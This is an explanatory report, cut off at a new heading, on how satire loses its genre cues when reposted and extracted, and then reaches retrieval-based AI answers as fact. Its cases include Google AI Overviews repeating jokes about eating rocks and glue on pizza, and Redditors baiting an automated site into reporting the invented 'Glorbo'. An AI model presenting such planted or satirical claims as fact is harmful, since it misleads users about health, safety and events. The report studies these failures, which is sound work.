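# How Reposted Satire Loses Its Genre Cues and Reaches AI Answers as Fact

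## How readers recognise satire and how a retrieval system reads a page

Satirical news is made-up or exaggerated news whose author expects readers to see that it is a joke. Most readers do, often from where the story appears, such as the website of *The Onion*, an American publication that runs invented news. Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions by fetching web pages and passing the text to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the fetched text is satire that somebody has copied to a page that doesn't show its origin, the model may report it as fact. How easily that happens depends on which cues human readers rely on and how many remain after software extracts a passage from the page for the model.

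### Satire, parody, in-jokes and hoaxes

Declercq (2018), in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, describes a consensus that satire has no definition, only a loose cluster of typical features such as ridicule, irony and moral criticism, and argues against it. Picasso's *Guernica* has plenty of moral criticism, attack and grotesquery, so it should be satire on the cluster view, but hardly anyone thinks it is. Declercq proposes instead that satire sets out both to critique and to entertain. This definition excludes *Guernica*, which Picasso did not paint to entertain, and the BBC panel show *Mock the Week*, whose jokes about politicians mostly take no moral position.

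Whether a joke takes a moral position hardly matters to how it becomes a false answer, since a joke without one can mislead a machine just as easily. This report therefore defines satire more widely, by the author's intent, as false or exaggerated content meant to criticise or amuse, and meant to be recognised as not literally true. *Fake News or Truth?* (Rubin, Conroy and colleagues, 2016) likewise treats satire as a kind of deception, but one that the author wants at least part of the audience to find out.

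A hoaxer wants people to believe the hoax, at least while it runs. Rubin and colleagues borrow the critic Gilbert Highet's contrast between a swindler, who profits while the lie stays undiscovered, and a satirist, who gets no credit for wit unless someone sees through the story.

Parody imitates a form, such as a news report or a research paper, for comic or critical effect. It overlaps with satire, and usage varies. *Defining "Fake News"* (Tandoc, Lim and Ling, 2017) reserves "satire" for programmes like *The Daily Show*, which joke about real events, and "parody" for the invented stories of *The Onion*. According to the paper, author and reader both understand the joke in each case.

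An in-joke depends on knowledge that only a particular community has. In 2011, *Esquire* magazine's politics blog put a picture of a siren above a mock news story. People who followed American political websites knew the siren as the trademark of the Drudge Report, a site famous for sensational headlines, and took it as irony. Readers who didn't know the trademark could not see the irony in the picture.

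All these definitions depend on intention, which is not a property of the words. An *Onion* story becomes a hoax when someone copies it word for word to an unlabelled site to collect clicks from people who believe it.

### Cues inside the text and around it

A genre cue is anything that shows a reader what kind of text they are reading. Some cues are in the text itself, such as an absurd claim, an expert with an impossible job title or a tone slightly too solemn for the subject. Surrounding cues include the site's name and web address, the section label, a disclaimer, the publication date and the neighbouring headlines.

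The *Esquire* story with the siren led to a lawsuit that produced an unusually careful list of such cues. The story falsely reported that the publisher Joseph Farah was recalling and pulping a book by Jerome Corsi, released the day before, which argued that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. Farah and Corsi sued for defamation and lost. In its appeal ruling, *Farah v. Esquire Magazine* (2013), the D.C. Circuit explained why a reader should have recognised the story as satire. Inside the text, the judges found a plot that contradicted everything Farah had been saying in public, a non-existent earlier book by Corsi about a "Great Moon Landing Cover-Up", and an anonymous source who swore far more than sources in news reports do. Around the text, they found *Esquire*'s record of similar pieces (one offered sex tips from Donald Rumsfeld) and a readership that knew the quarrel over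 Obama's birth certificate well. The court held that even if no single element would have convinced a reasonable reader that the story was satire, together they left no other conclusion.

That reasonable reader is a legal construct, and some actual readers were unsure or fooled. According to the complaint, news organisations contacted Farah to ask whether the story was true, customers wanted refunds and bookshops began taking the book off their shelves. About ninety minutes after publication, *Esquire* added a note saying the piece was satire. Its lawyer also pointed to a "humor" tag, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported was in small type at the end of the article.

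The court assumed a reader who knows the blog, the magazine and the feud. Someone who reads the same paragraphs on another site lacks most of that context and must rely mainly on the moon-landing book and the swearing to recognise the satire. Satire was also mistaken for news before the web. The D.C. Circuit itself recalled Benjamin Franklin's "Speech of Miss Polly Baker", an invented news story mocking New England's treatment of unwed mothers, which publishers on both sides of the Atlantic reprinted as actual news.

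Deadpan news parody suffers most from copying. Its comedy depends on closely imitating the news, and every obvious joke in the text weakens the imitation a little, so a skilled parodist can rely on the masthead to signal that the piece is satire. Tandoc and colleagues note that little distinguishes *The Onion* from a mainstream news source except boasts such as a readership of 4.3 trillion. Christianity Today cites a story in which John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, describes an attack on two Saudi oil tankers as "an attack on all Americans". The story sounds plausible until the reader learns that *The Onion* published it. On Facebook or Twitter, readers can easily miss even that because, as Rubin and colleagues observe, a shared *Onion* article has the same visual format as one from *The New York Times*.

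### From web page to answer

A retrieval system does much of its work before anyone asks a question, starting with crawling. A program requests the page at each web address and stores its HTML, the marked-up code from which a browser draws the page. A disclaimer on an "About" page has a separate address, so it isn't stored with the article, and a logo may be a picture without any text. A notice that a script adds as the page opens is missing unless the crawler runs scripts. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a project that built a text extractor and a large training collection, lists running scripts among its future work. If a satirical site blocks crawlers and a site with a copy allows them, the system collects only the copy.

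Most surrounding cues probably disappear in the next step, text extraction. An extractor separates the main text of a page from boilerplate such as menus, advertisements, sidebars and footers. Trafilatura, a widely used extractor, applies a series of rules (Barbaresi, 2021). It first discards parts of the HTML whose names mark them as unwanted, such as a block of the class "nav". It then looks for blocks whose names suggest an article, such as "entry-content", and checks their type, their length and how much of their text consists of links. If the result looks faulty, it runs two other extractors as backups and compares the outputs, mostly by length. If nothing has worked, it collects any remaining element that may hold useful text. Rules like these tend to remove satire labels, because a label is typically a short link near the edge of the page.

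Docs.rs' *Crate trafilatura*, the documentation for a version of the tool in the programming language Rust, shows the principle on a simple example page with a menu, a one-sentence article and a copyright footer. The extractor removes the menu and footer and keeps the article. It would also remove a footer that read "All stories on this site are fictional".

Developers also score extractors in a way that rewards removing the parts of a page where a satire label may appear. Trafilatura's *Evaluation* uses 750 documents containing 2,236 segments of wanted text and 2,250 segments of boilerplate, which includes side columns, additional headers, and author and footer information. In the 2022 results, the standard version of Trafilatura reached a precision of 0.914 (the share of returned segments that were wanted) and a recall of 0.904 (the share of wanted segments that it returned). These figures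 imply that it let through about 190 boilerplate segments, or one in twelve. A plain converter called html_text, which doesn't try to find the main text, let through about 1,900, or 85%. The boilerplate segments are items such as addresses and social-network links, and nobody counted satire labels among them, but Trafilatura would probably remove a label in a footer or sidebar about as often. It also missed nearly one in ten wanted segments, so an extractor can lose a punch line too.

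Newer extractors use a language model instead of rules but exclude much the same material. The extractor by Ma and colleagues deletes "header" and "aside" elements before its model sorts the remaining blocks into main content and other. Web designers often put the section label, byline and date in the header. The guidelines for the accompanying benchmark also exclude sidebars of related articles, copyright footers, usernames and timestamps. To save computing time, the system derives extraction rules from one representative page and applies them to all pages built on the same template, often thousands on one site, so a rule that removes the satire label from one page will remove it from all of them. *ReScraper* (2026) counts a list of related links or tags as boilerplate in its grading instructions, so an extraction that kept *Esquire*'s "humor" tag would have received a lower grade.

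Extractors discard footers because on nearly every web page the footer is noise. The cues can still survive as metadata, since Trafilatura can also extract the title, site name, author, date, categories and tags into fields separate from the text, and several of its output formats include them. Whether the words "The Onion" reach the model then depends on whether an engineer keeps the field and passes it on. The choice of tool matters too. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three extractors on the same web crawl and found that they captured surprisingly different portions of the web. Companies that run AI search seldom publish which extractor they use, so the open tools are evidence of what a typical pipeline loses, but only indirect evidence about any particular product.

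After extraction, the system removes duplicates, keeping one of several near-identical texts. If it keeps the repost, it discards the labelled original.

A retrieval system splits long texts into passages, often of a few hundred words, so that it can later give the model only the relevant part. A passage from the middle of an article has no headline unless the software attaches one. Rubin and colleagues noticed that satirical stories tend to introduce new, unfamiliar names in their closing lines as an ironic non sequitur. If the software splits the text just above those lines, it separates them from the more newslike part of the story.

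Indexing makes the passages searchable, and ranking picks the best matches for a question. In the setup of Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, one neural network turns the question *q* into a list of numbers *E*(*q*), another turns each passage *p* into a list *F*(*p*), and the system ranks the passages by the inner product of the two:

score(*q*, *p*) = *E*(*q*) · *F*(*p*)

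The retrieval system keeps the 200 passages with the highest scores. A passage scores high when it is about the same thing as the question. The score has no separate term for the site, the date or whether the author was serious. Commercial search engines use other signals as well, and Google states that AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, rely on its core ranking systems to find relevant, high-quality pages. That should help more against a joke on a disreputable site than against one on a respectable site.

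Finally, the model receives the question and the top passages and writes an answer. Google built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support, and argues that they therefore generally don't make things up the way other chatbots might. This safeguard doesn't catch false claims in the source, so a model that sticks closely to a satirical passage will reproduce its false claims accurately. Reichman and colleagues add that earlier question-answering systems prompt the model for an answer or a summary and generally overlook the text's connotation. Most retrieval benchmarks use neutral, Wikipedia-style prose, so a system can do well on them without having to recognise jokes.

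### Training, retrieval and data voids

A joke can also reach an answer through training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text before anyone uses it. Much of that text has gone through the same kind of extractor. Ma and colleagues list two large training collections, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, that use Trafilatura, and two more, DCLM and Dolma, that use a comparable tool called Resiliparse. What a model learns in training is spread over its parameters with no web address attached, and includes nothing published after a cutoff date. Retrieved text arrives at the time of the question, nearly word for word, from an address that someone can check and the search company can block the same day. Training can also help a model interpret retrieved text. A model trained on a famous *Onion* story and its source may recognise a bare copy later, but it has no such memory of a joke from last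 week.

A retrieval system is more likely to return a joke when few serious pages cover the same topic. A topic with little high-quality content is called a data void, or what Google also calls an "information gap". For a common medical question, thousands of serious pages can outrank a joke. But ranking is relative, so a joke may rank first when no serious writer has covered the subject, as happened with Google's answer to a question about how many rocks to eat. Satire has an advantage in these cases because serious writers rarely bother to refute absurd premises.

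### An invented example

Suppose a satirical site called *The Weekly Turnip* publishes a story on 1 April under the headline "Dentists Urge Public to Give Teeth One Day Off a Week". The story quotes Dr Maud Molar of the Institute for Jaw Leisure, recommends twenty-four hours a week without chewing, and ends by reporting that the wisdom teeth have asked for a pension. The page also has a "Satire" section label, a "humour" tag, a footer stating that all stories are fictional, and a neighbouring headline about a man who has finished the internet.

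A dental supply shop pastes the story into its blog, keeps the tag, and adds "via The Weekly Turnip" at the foot. A health-tips site rewrites the blog post. It changes Dr Molar to "a dental researcher", keeps the pension as a light ending, and moves the credit and the tag to the bottom of the page in small type. A crawler fetches the health-tips page, the extractor discards the footer, including the credit and the tag, and the splitter cuts the text just before the last paragraph.

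| Stage | Surrounding cues left | Cues left inside the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | Site name and address, "Satire" label, disclaimer, 1 April date, neighbouring headline, "humour" tag | Odd advice, Dr Molar and the institute, pension joke |
| Copy on the shop's blog | Credit line, "humour" tag | Odd advice, Dr Molar and the institute, pension joke |
| Rewrite on the health-tips site | Credit line, "humour" tag | Odd advice, pension joke |
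| Extracted text | None | Odd advice, pension joke |
| Retrieved passage | None | Odd advice |

Someone now asks a chatbot how often teeth need a rest. No dentist has written about this, so the reposted passage ranks first, and the model answers that a dental researcher recommends one day a week without chewing. The only remaining warning is that the advice is odd, but noticing this takes some knowledge of teeth, and the advice slightly resembles real advice about resting muscles. If the system had kept the web address and shown it to the model, the claim would have looked more credible, because the address belonged to a health site.

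## Documented cases of jokes that became AI answers

Real cases are less clear-cut than Dr Molar's. Since 2024, journalists have documented a handful of jokes that were repeated as fact in AI answers, nearly all of them in Google's AI Overviews. Two of the jokes had copies on other websites, and comparing the versions shows which cues each copy lost. The others seem to have reached the AI answers directly from their original pages, so copying makes the mistake easier but isn't necessary for it.

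### The Onion's advice to eat rocks

In 2021 *The Onion* published a short article in which geologists at UC Berkeley complain that the American diet lacks sediment. They recommend eating at least one small rock a day, and a Dr Joseph Granger suggests hiding the rocks in peanut butter or ice cream for people who dislike the taste. Anyone who reads to the end should have little doubt that the article is satire. The serving sizes go up to a "medium-sized" cobblestone weighing five pounds, and in the last sentence the geologists issue a warning because several Americans were hospitalized after trying to eat boulders.

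ResFrac, which makes software for simulating hydraulic fracturing, posted the story on its website the same year. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) has the *Onion* headline and text, followed by a link labelled "Read the full article". In May 2024 the company added a note explaining that it had posted the story because the photograph *The Onion* used showed a geophysicist who advises ResFrac. The Journal, an Irish news site, wrote that ResFrac had scraped the text, which suggests automated copying, but the company's explanation suggests that someone recognised a colleague and shared the joke.

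ResFrac credited *The Onion* only through that link. The name doesn't appear above the 2024 note, so visitors had to follow the link or look at its address to learn who wrote the story. People who knew the adviser probably got the joke anyway. An extractor that keeps a link's text but drops its address would have reduced the credit to "Read the full article", which makes the text look like a summary of something longer and more serious.

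The copy therefore lost *The Onion*'s masthead, web address and neighbouring headlines, but kept every cue in the story itself. It also gained a misleading cue, because a company that models how rock fractures looks like a credible source on rocks.

Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the US in May 2024. On 24 May, Molloy (2024) reported in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion* that a search for how many rocks to eat each day produced advice from "UC Berkeley geologists" to eat at least one small rock. According to The Journal, the answer cited ResFrac, repeated the fictional doctor's advice, and suggested gravel, geodes or pebbles with each meal. The Journal's description includes the ice cream and the peanut butter but not the cobblestone or the boulders. If the full answer also left them out, the summary removed the most obvious satirical cues that had survived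 reposting. That would be unsurprising, since a model extracting a recommendation would be likely to omit a closing sentence about hospital admissions.

Another version of the answer left out even the geologists. Fortune (2024) quoted an Overview shown to a reporter, according to which "the right rocks" can be good for you because of the minerals in them. This version presented the claim as Google's own health information, without attributing it to scientists.

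Google's search ranking also failed, apparently picking out the joke without help from the language model. In a post that The Journal reproduced, Tom Warren noted that the rock advice also appeared in featured snippets, the older boxes that show a passage from a web page above the ordinary results. Defector's *Google's Got Nothing But Wrong Answers* reported that the ResFrac page was the first search result for questions about eating rocks. A snippet looks like a quotation from a website, though, and a reader may judge it as one.

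At the end of the month, Google explained that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any serious page dealt with the question, so the system had found a satirical story that a geological software company had republished. PC Gamer mocked this as telling users to be ashamed of their silly questions. This data void explains why a joke could rank first, but the system still didn't have to answer. Google seems to have accepted this, because one of its remedies was better detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an Overview.

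Google said it had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and humour in Overviews and on user-generated content that could offer misleading advice. It also restricted Overviews for questions where they hadn't proved helpful and tightened the conditions for showing them on health topics. Google didn't explain in the post how it identifies satire. A filter based on a list of satirical publishers would block *The Onion* but not ResFrac's repost.

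The Journal reported that Google was also manually disabling Overviews for individual queries that produced wrong answers. In its post, Google emphasized updates that help with broad sets of queries, and it may well have done both. But a manual block alone could have removed the rocks answer, so the answer's disappearance is weak evidence that the broader updates worked.

Another *Onion* joke appeared in an Overview the same month, though no reposted copy was reported. The Overview gave "black" as the colour of the highlighters the CIA uses, and The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* identified this as an *Onion* joke from 2005. The joke is that a black highlighter hides the words it marks, which the one-word answer doesn't convey.

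### A roundabout record in Wales

Ben Black, a journalist who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life in South Wales, began publishing invented stories for April Fools' Day in 2018. On 1 April 2020 he reported that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. According to Cwmbran Life's *Four roundabouts in Cwmbran* (2020), the town had 33 roundabouts in 12 square kilometres (2.75 per square kilometre) and had taken the title from Milton Keynes in England, which had 130 in 89 square kilometres (1.46 per square kilometre). Black recalled in the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* that he had made up the number per square kilometre and added a fake quote from a resident.

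This story is much less obviously a joke than the rocks story. Cwmbran is a new town with a lot of roundabouts, the division is correct, and a local paper could run such an item on any day of the year. The most obvious joke comes near the end, where the resident, Brian Dougal, offers new lyrics to the Welsh comic rap group Goldie Lookin' Chain and rhymes "kilometre" with "closer". The only other clues were the date and, for regular readers, the memory of earlier pranks.

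The page now opens with a note identifying it as the site's April Fools' story for 2020. According to the BBC, Black marked the story as a prank on the afternoon he published it. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* says he labelled it five years later, after he found the AI answer. The BBC is probably right, because it interviewed Black. If so, the false answer appeared even though the original page had carried a clear label for almost five years.

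At least one copy was published on 1 April itself. Hooper (2020), in *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts*, rewrote the story in four short paragraphs for UPI, an American news agency. The time stamp is 10:52 a.m. If that is US Eastern time, it was 3:52 p.m. in Wales, and Hooper may have seen the page before or after Black labelled it.

Hooper kept the two averages and one quote from Dougal, and credited Cwmbran Life, but dropped the rap verse. UPI ran the piece under "Odd News", where readers expect stories that are strange but true, so those who found the record peculiar had a reason not to doubt it. The only remaining hint of a prank was the "April 1" at the start of the text.

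When the website ArcaMax republished UPI's *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts* (2020) under "Weird News", it kept the agency's name at the start but dropped even the date after it. A copyright line at the end gives only the year.

The day after publishing, Black found that a larger national news site had taken the story without his permission. He tried to get it removed, but it was still online when he spoke to the BBC in 2025. The BBC doesn't name the site, and no published account connects it with UPI or ArcaMax.

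On 1 April 2025, Black searched for his old pranks and found an AI Overview with the claim that Cwmbran reportedly has the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. His screenshot shows the same claim below the Overview, in an article by LearnDrive, a website about learning to drive. The Overview's claim may have come from LearnDrive, but the screenshot isn't enough to confirm this. Google told the BBC it was looking into the matter.

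A model could have identified the rocks story as satire from its wording, because ResFrac copied the absurd parts along with the rest. UPI's rewrite contains no comparable cues. A model that read only this version would have had to treat the date as a warning sign or check the claim with Guinness World Records. The word "reportedly" in the Overview marks the claim as second-hand but doesn't tell the user that the original source was joking. Google had promised ten months earlier to limit satire, but it is hard to see how a satire filter could catch a text that no longer reads like satire.

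Searching further wouldn't necessarily have helped a doubtful user either. UPI, ArcaMax and LearnDrive all agree about the record, and a reader couldn't tell from the UPI text that they were all repeating a single invented figure. Black worried that someone in Scotland might look up roads in Wales and find a false story. He told the BBC that the experience had put him off and he wouldn't publish a fake story again.

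### Satire taken from its own site

The Needling is a satirical site that describes itself as "Seattle's Only Real Fake News". In 2022 it published a story whose headline said geologists promise that Mount Rainier, the volcano near Seattle, won't erupt during your lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". GeekWire reported in June 2024 that the story had begun appearing in AI Overviews in May, in searches about Mount Rainier erupting. Alexa Vaughn, who founded The Needling, said it stayed there for a few days before it was "fixed".

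GeekWire describes the Overview as featuring The Needling's own story and mentions no copy. The site's name, address and slogan were all available, but the system either discarded them before writing the answer or gave them too little weight. Better records of where copies come from would not have improved this answer, because the system already had the original.

Google's explanation for the rocks answer also fits this case poorly. Mount Rainier is one of the most closely studied volcanoes in the United States, and geologists have written a great deal about it, so the topic is not a data void. A narrower question, such as whether the volcano will erupt in the searcher's lifetime, may have fewer direct answers, and GeekWire doesn't give the exact wording of the searches. The mistake is potentially more serious than the one about rocks because, without its last six words, the headline is a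 reassuring forecast that people living below the volcano might believe.

Vaughn described a similar failure at Meta, whose software had begun to summarise the comments under Facebook posts. Under a link to a Needling story, the summary described some comments as humorous and others as sceptical about "the report's claims". Readers' laughter is one of the cues around a story that it is satire. Here the laughter was the software's main input, but the summary still called the story a report.

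The case of the microscopic bees is harder to reconstruct. In February 2025, Google users who searched for "bees in my computer" got an Overview with the false claim that tiny bees power modern computers. Alex Kidman, a technology journalist, repeated the search from Australia for Alex Reviews Tech and got the same claim, though results seemed to vary by country. Kidman traced the answer to a 2021 April Fools' post and mentions no copy of it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), which opens with the case, mentions none either. On the published evidence, Google seems to have taken this joke too from the original post, but nobody has ruled out a copy in between.

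Shao calls the bees an AI hallucination, using a definition that covers any inaccurate output that looks plausible. Google uses the term more narrowly, for things a model makes up, which excludes the bees because a source described them.

### Two jokes from Reddit

In May 2024 an AI Overview included advice to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users…* traced the tip to an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called Fucksmith.

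The glue comment is an in-joke only in a loose sense, since anyone who has used glue can tell it isn't serious. Regular Reddit readers also expect some replies to a sincere question to be deadpan nonsense, and they can see the username, which suggests that the cooking advice shouldn't be trusted. Extractors often treat usernames as boilerplate, so the model may have received the comment without that cue.

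Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its data, and 404 Media presented the glue answer as a result of that deal. The article doesn't establish whether the comment reached the model through the deal or through ordinary crawling. The difference matters because data that comes directly from a forum can include the username, the surrounding replies and the votes in separate fields. If Google had these fields and didn't use them, text extraction didn't cause the error.

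Google acknowledged the glue answer and attributed it to "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums, though it said forums are often a great source of first-hand information. Ryan Meade, the company's public policy manager in Ireland, told an Irish parliamentary committee that most of the misleading results came from searches for uncommon information with few results, according to The Journal. The pizza question doesn't fit that description, since plenty of serious pages covered it. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* objected that getting cheese to stick to pizza is a normal thing to look up, and that the search engine had handled the question fine before it had AI answers.

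The other Reddit joke targeted a machine from the start. In July 2023, players of the online game *World of Warcraft* noticed that a blog called The Portal seemed to be turning their Reddit discussions into articles. Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* describes The Portal as a publisher of gaming content "powered by Z League", an app that brings players together. A user called kaefer_kriegerin tested this by posting enthusiastically about the arrival of Glorbo, a made-up feature that nobody described. Others joined in, and according to Kotaku, one commenter called it the best change since a quest to depose "Quackion, the Aspect of Ducks".

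The Portal reported the joke as news on 20 July, according to Know Your Meme's *Glorbo AI Bait*, in an article announcing that players were excited for Glorbo's introduction. The byline was "Lucy Reed". Kotaku, citing the gaming site Wowhead, reported that this name appeared on as many as 83 articles a day.

The software kept the clearest cue that Glorbo was a joke. Platformer's *What should newsrooms do with AI?* quotes the passage in which the article repeats kaefer_kriegerin's hope that "some major bot operated news websites" would write about Glorbo, and presents it as excitement about the new feature. A reader who knows nothing about *World of Warcraft* can tell from that sentence alone that something is wrong, so the text here contained enough information and the software failed to use it.

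The joke lost its surrounding thread when it moved from Reddit to The Portal. Redditors had just been complaining about automated articles and were answering one invented fact with another, while The Portal presented Glorbo under a news headline with a reporter's name. Less than a week later, according to Film Stories' *Another AI-driven news site tricked into writing about Glorbo*, another automated site, Tech Briefly, published a guide to finding the "secret boss Glorbo" in a different game, *Destiny 2*, with instructions of a sort. Because the invented word was an almost perfect data void, a player who searched for help with Glorbo would have found a page that exactly matched the question.

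Contemporary reports on Glorbo describe automated websites repeating the joke, but none describes a chatbot or AI search answer doing so. Z League deleted its article, apparently after noticing the prank, as TheWrap's *Reddit Baits AI-Driven Website Into Posting Fake News* reported, though an archived copy remains. The case therefore documents only the early part of a possible reposting chain, in which software turns a forum joke into something that looks like news. Later pranks and experiments, such as the invented disease bixonimania and a journalist's made-up article about hot dogs, targeted chatbots directly.

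Fortune compared the errors in AI Overviews to "Googlebombs", pranks in which people manipulated Google into showing a chosen page for an unrelated search. Glorbo resembles those pranks because its authors set out to fool a system. *The Onion*, Black and The Needling wrote for people and weren't trying to fool a system, so defences that detect deliberate manipulation by looking for coordination or spam would find neither in their stories.

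### What case reports cannot show

Google confirmed the answers about rocks and glue. For the others, the evidence is the account of the person who saw the answer, sometimes with a screenshot.

| Joke | Who reported seeing the answer | Google's reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Many users and journalists; ResFrac also noticed | Confirmed it and explained the cause |
| Glue on pizza | Many users and journalists | Gave it as an example of bad forum advice |
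| CIA highlighters | Ben Collins of *The Onion*, on social media | None specific to this answer |
| Mount Rainier | Alexa Vaughn of The Needling | None specific to this answer |
| Roundabouts | Ben Black, with a screenshot | Said it was looking into it |
| Microscopic bees | Alex Kidman, after repeating the search | None specific to this answer |

Screenshots alone are poor evidence. In its May 2024 post, Google said there were a very large number of fakes, and that Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Google had an interest in casting doubt on embarrassing screenshots, but only Google could check its records, and it didn't publish a list of which other screenshots were real.

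Repeating a search later seldom settles the question. Language Log's *AI Overview jokes*, written during another fad for odd answers in February 2025, called the results "a moving target", either because Google was fixing them or because language models produce different text on different occasions. Publicity can also change later results. After May 2024, a great many web pages explained that nobody should eat rocks, so a correct answer about eating rocks today doesn't show how the system would treat an obscure joke.

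The reports also don't show what happened inside the system. A journalist can compare the original page with a copy and see that a label is missing, but only the company can see which passage the model received and whether the site's name came with it. For the rocks, the visible link to ResFrac and Google's confirmation make the joke's route to the answer fairly certain. For the roundabouts, the best available clue is a link below the answer.

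How often such answers appear is unknown. Google reported finding content-policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an Overview, but that figure counts only answers that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. It leaves out answers that are merely wrong, such as one giving a false record for roundabouts.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. People went looking for ridiculous answers in May 2024, and Google noticed new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. An answer about eating rocks spreads because it is funny, while a dull and plausible one may never get noticed. Black found the roundabout answer only because he had written the joke and went looking for it. Nobody writes an article when a search system finds an *Onion* story and correctly ignores it. *The Onion* alone has published thousands of stories,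 and without knowing how many the system retrieved and recognised as satire, there is no way to tell whether such failures are common or rare.

The best-documented joke cases date from 2023 to 2025, but the underlying problem persisted in 2026. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how the reporter came across the fictional website of a real company through Google's AI-assisted search while finishing a ProPublica investigation. The supposed multinational oil storage business shared its phone numbers with a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an OB-GYN office. It isn't clear that anyone meant the site as a joke, so the case is evidence about fiction in general more than about satire.

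Systematic audits can supply the totals that individual cases lack. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines when Overviews appear, how good their sources are and how closely their claims follow those sources. Checking claims against their sources can miss satire altogether. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries…*, reported on an analysis in which one in nine claims lacked support from the source. The advice to eat a small rock every day would have counted as supported, because the page that Google cited did recommend it.

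## Copied satire and what human readers believe

Publishers were repeating jokes as fact long before search engines existed. On 28 December 1917 the *New York Evening Mail* ran *A Neglected Anniversary*, an invented history of the bathtub by the journalist H. L. Mencken. He complained that the country had just ignored the seventy-fifth anniversary of its first bathtub: "Not a plumber fired a salute or hung out a flag." Other journalists repeated the details and academics cited them. According to *H. L. Mencken*, an online edition of the hoax, President Harry Truman used some of them in a speech on public health.

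Mencken confessed to the hoax on the front page of the *Chicago Tribune* in May 1926, calling the article a "tissue of absurdities, all of them deliberate and most of them obvious". Yet Appalachian History's *H.L. Mencken in the bathtub* (2015) quotes his complaint from 1949 that hardly a month went by without somebody reprinting the story as fact. Editors at the history magazine American Heritage also believed it. In *A Tale Of A Tub* (2024), they admitted that they had picked it up from another publication, the *Gilcrease Gazette*, and that twenty readers had caught the mistake.

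A front-page confession is about as prominent as a correction can be, but it doesn't change the copies already printed elsewhere. Ben Black's note on the Cwmbran roundabout story had the same weakness. Most of the people who reprinted Mencken were probably just careless. On the web, some people copy jokes for money and have a reason to remove the signs that they're jokes.

### One operator and 104 websites

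In December 2019 the website AJUAnews reported that a Trump rally in Chicago had drawn more than 150,000 people. No such rally took place, and its photograph showed the 1985 Live Aid concert. Funke (2020) traced the story for the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact in *How a disinformation network exploited satire to become a popular source*. It came from America's Last Line of Defense, a network of sites on which Christopher Blair publishes invented political stories. Blair's sites carry disclaimers, but AJUAnews copied the story without one.

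The copy collected nearly 200,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook, roughly fourteen times as many as Blair's original, which collected about 14,000. The missing disclaimer may have helped, but the comparison can't prove it. People often shared AJUAnews stories in large Facebook groups for fans of Donald Trump or Fox News, and that alone could explain much of the difference. The site had published just over 30 stories since it opened that month, and Funke found that almost all of them came directly from Blair's network.

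A privacy setting hid the owner of AJUAnews, so PolitiFact looked for similar sites. It checked public records of who had registered each web address, ran advanced Google searches, and compared tracking codes from AdSense, Google's service for placing advertisements on other people's websites. AdSense pays site owners, so if two sites share a code, the same person probably collects the money from both. From this evidence, PolitiFact concluded that one person or organisation appeared to run at least 104 sites.

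Many of the sites shared 13 tracking codes between them. Most were less than six months old, and nearly all used the same hosting company. They had names like "Dos Palos News" and "Ohio Press Pro", similar basic templates and the same polls about Trump. Ten of the registration records gave locations in Pakistan. Funke traced the network's most common byline to an email address, and the address to an account on Black Hat World, a forum where marketers trade tricks for manipulating search rankings. Profiles linked to the account gave the name of a man from Pakistan, who didn't answer PolitiFact's messages.

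A shared payment code is much stronger evidence of a common owner than a cheap hosting company or a free template, which thousands of unrelated people use. But the codes divide the network into as many as 13 groups, so the case for a single owner of all of them depends partly on the weaker resemblances. David Carroll, a media design professor whom Funke interviewed, said he would expect a fraudster to use several codes to avoid detection. That is plausible, but it makes the single-owner theory harder to disprove.

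The figure of 104 is a count of websites and a poor measure of how much satire they copied. Some of the sites covered quilting or mental health. Many republished Blair's stories, but they also took material from other satirists and from conspiracy sites.

### Why anyone copies a joke

AdSense makes it easy to earn money from copied stories. Google finds the advertisers, matches them to the page and handles the payments, so the site owner only has to attract visitors. The owner doesn't have to write a copied story, and already knows from the original's popularity that people will click on it. Carroll called the business "absurdly lucrative, almost like printing money", because a site owner can buy visits cheaply through targeted Facebook ads and earn more from the ads on the page. Funke doesn't say whether this operator bought visits this way.

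The suspected operator's posts on Black Hat World make the business look less lucrative. In 2014 the user estimated earning about $1,000 a month from AdSense, and in 2019 wrote of having spent almost $100,000 on search marketing over eight years. At a steady $1,000 a month, AdSense would have brought in $96,000 over eight years, barely enough to cover the marketing. The user also bought and sold websites and Facebook pages, which may have been more profitable.

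Other people had been copying Blair for years. Gillin (2017), in *If you're fooled by fake news, this man probably wrote it*, reported that fake-news authors were posting his stories on their own sites, hoping to profit. *The Ultimate Christopher Blair and America's Last Line of Defense Reading List* (2018), a collection of coverage from Lead Stories, another fact-checking site, notes that Macedonian websites often copied his stories directly. Some earlier copiers tried to make money another way. Funke cites BuzzFeed News reporting that sites run from Macedonia, Kosovo and Georgia used the stories to try to install malicious software on readers' computers.

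Facebook took down several pages and accounts after PolitiFact reported them. Removals like this limit how far a copied story spreads on Facebook, but the copy stays on the web, where a search engine's crawler can still find it.

### Whether Blair writes satire

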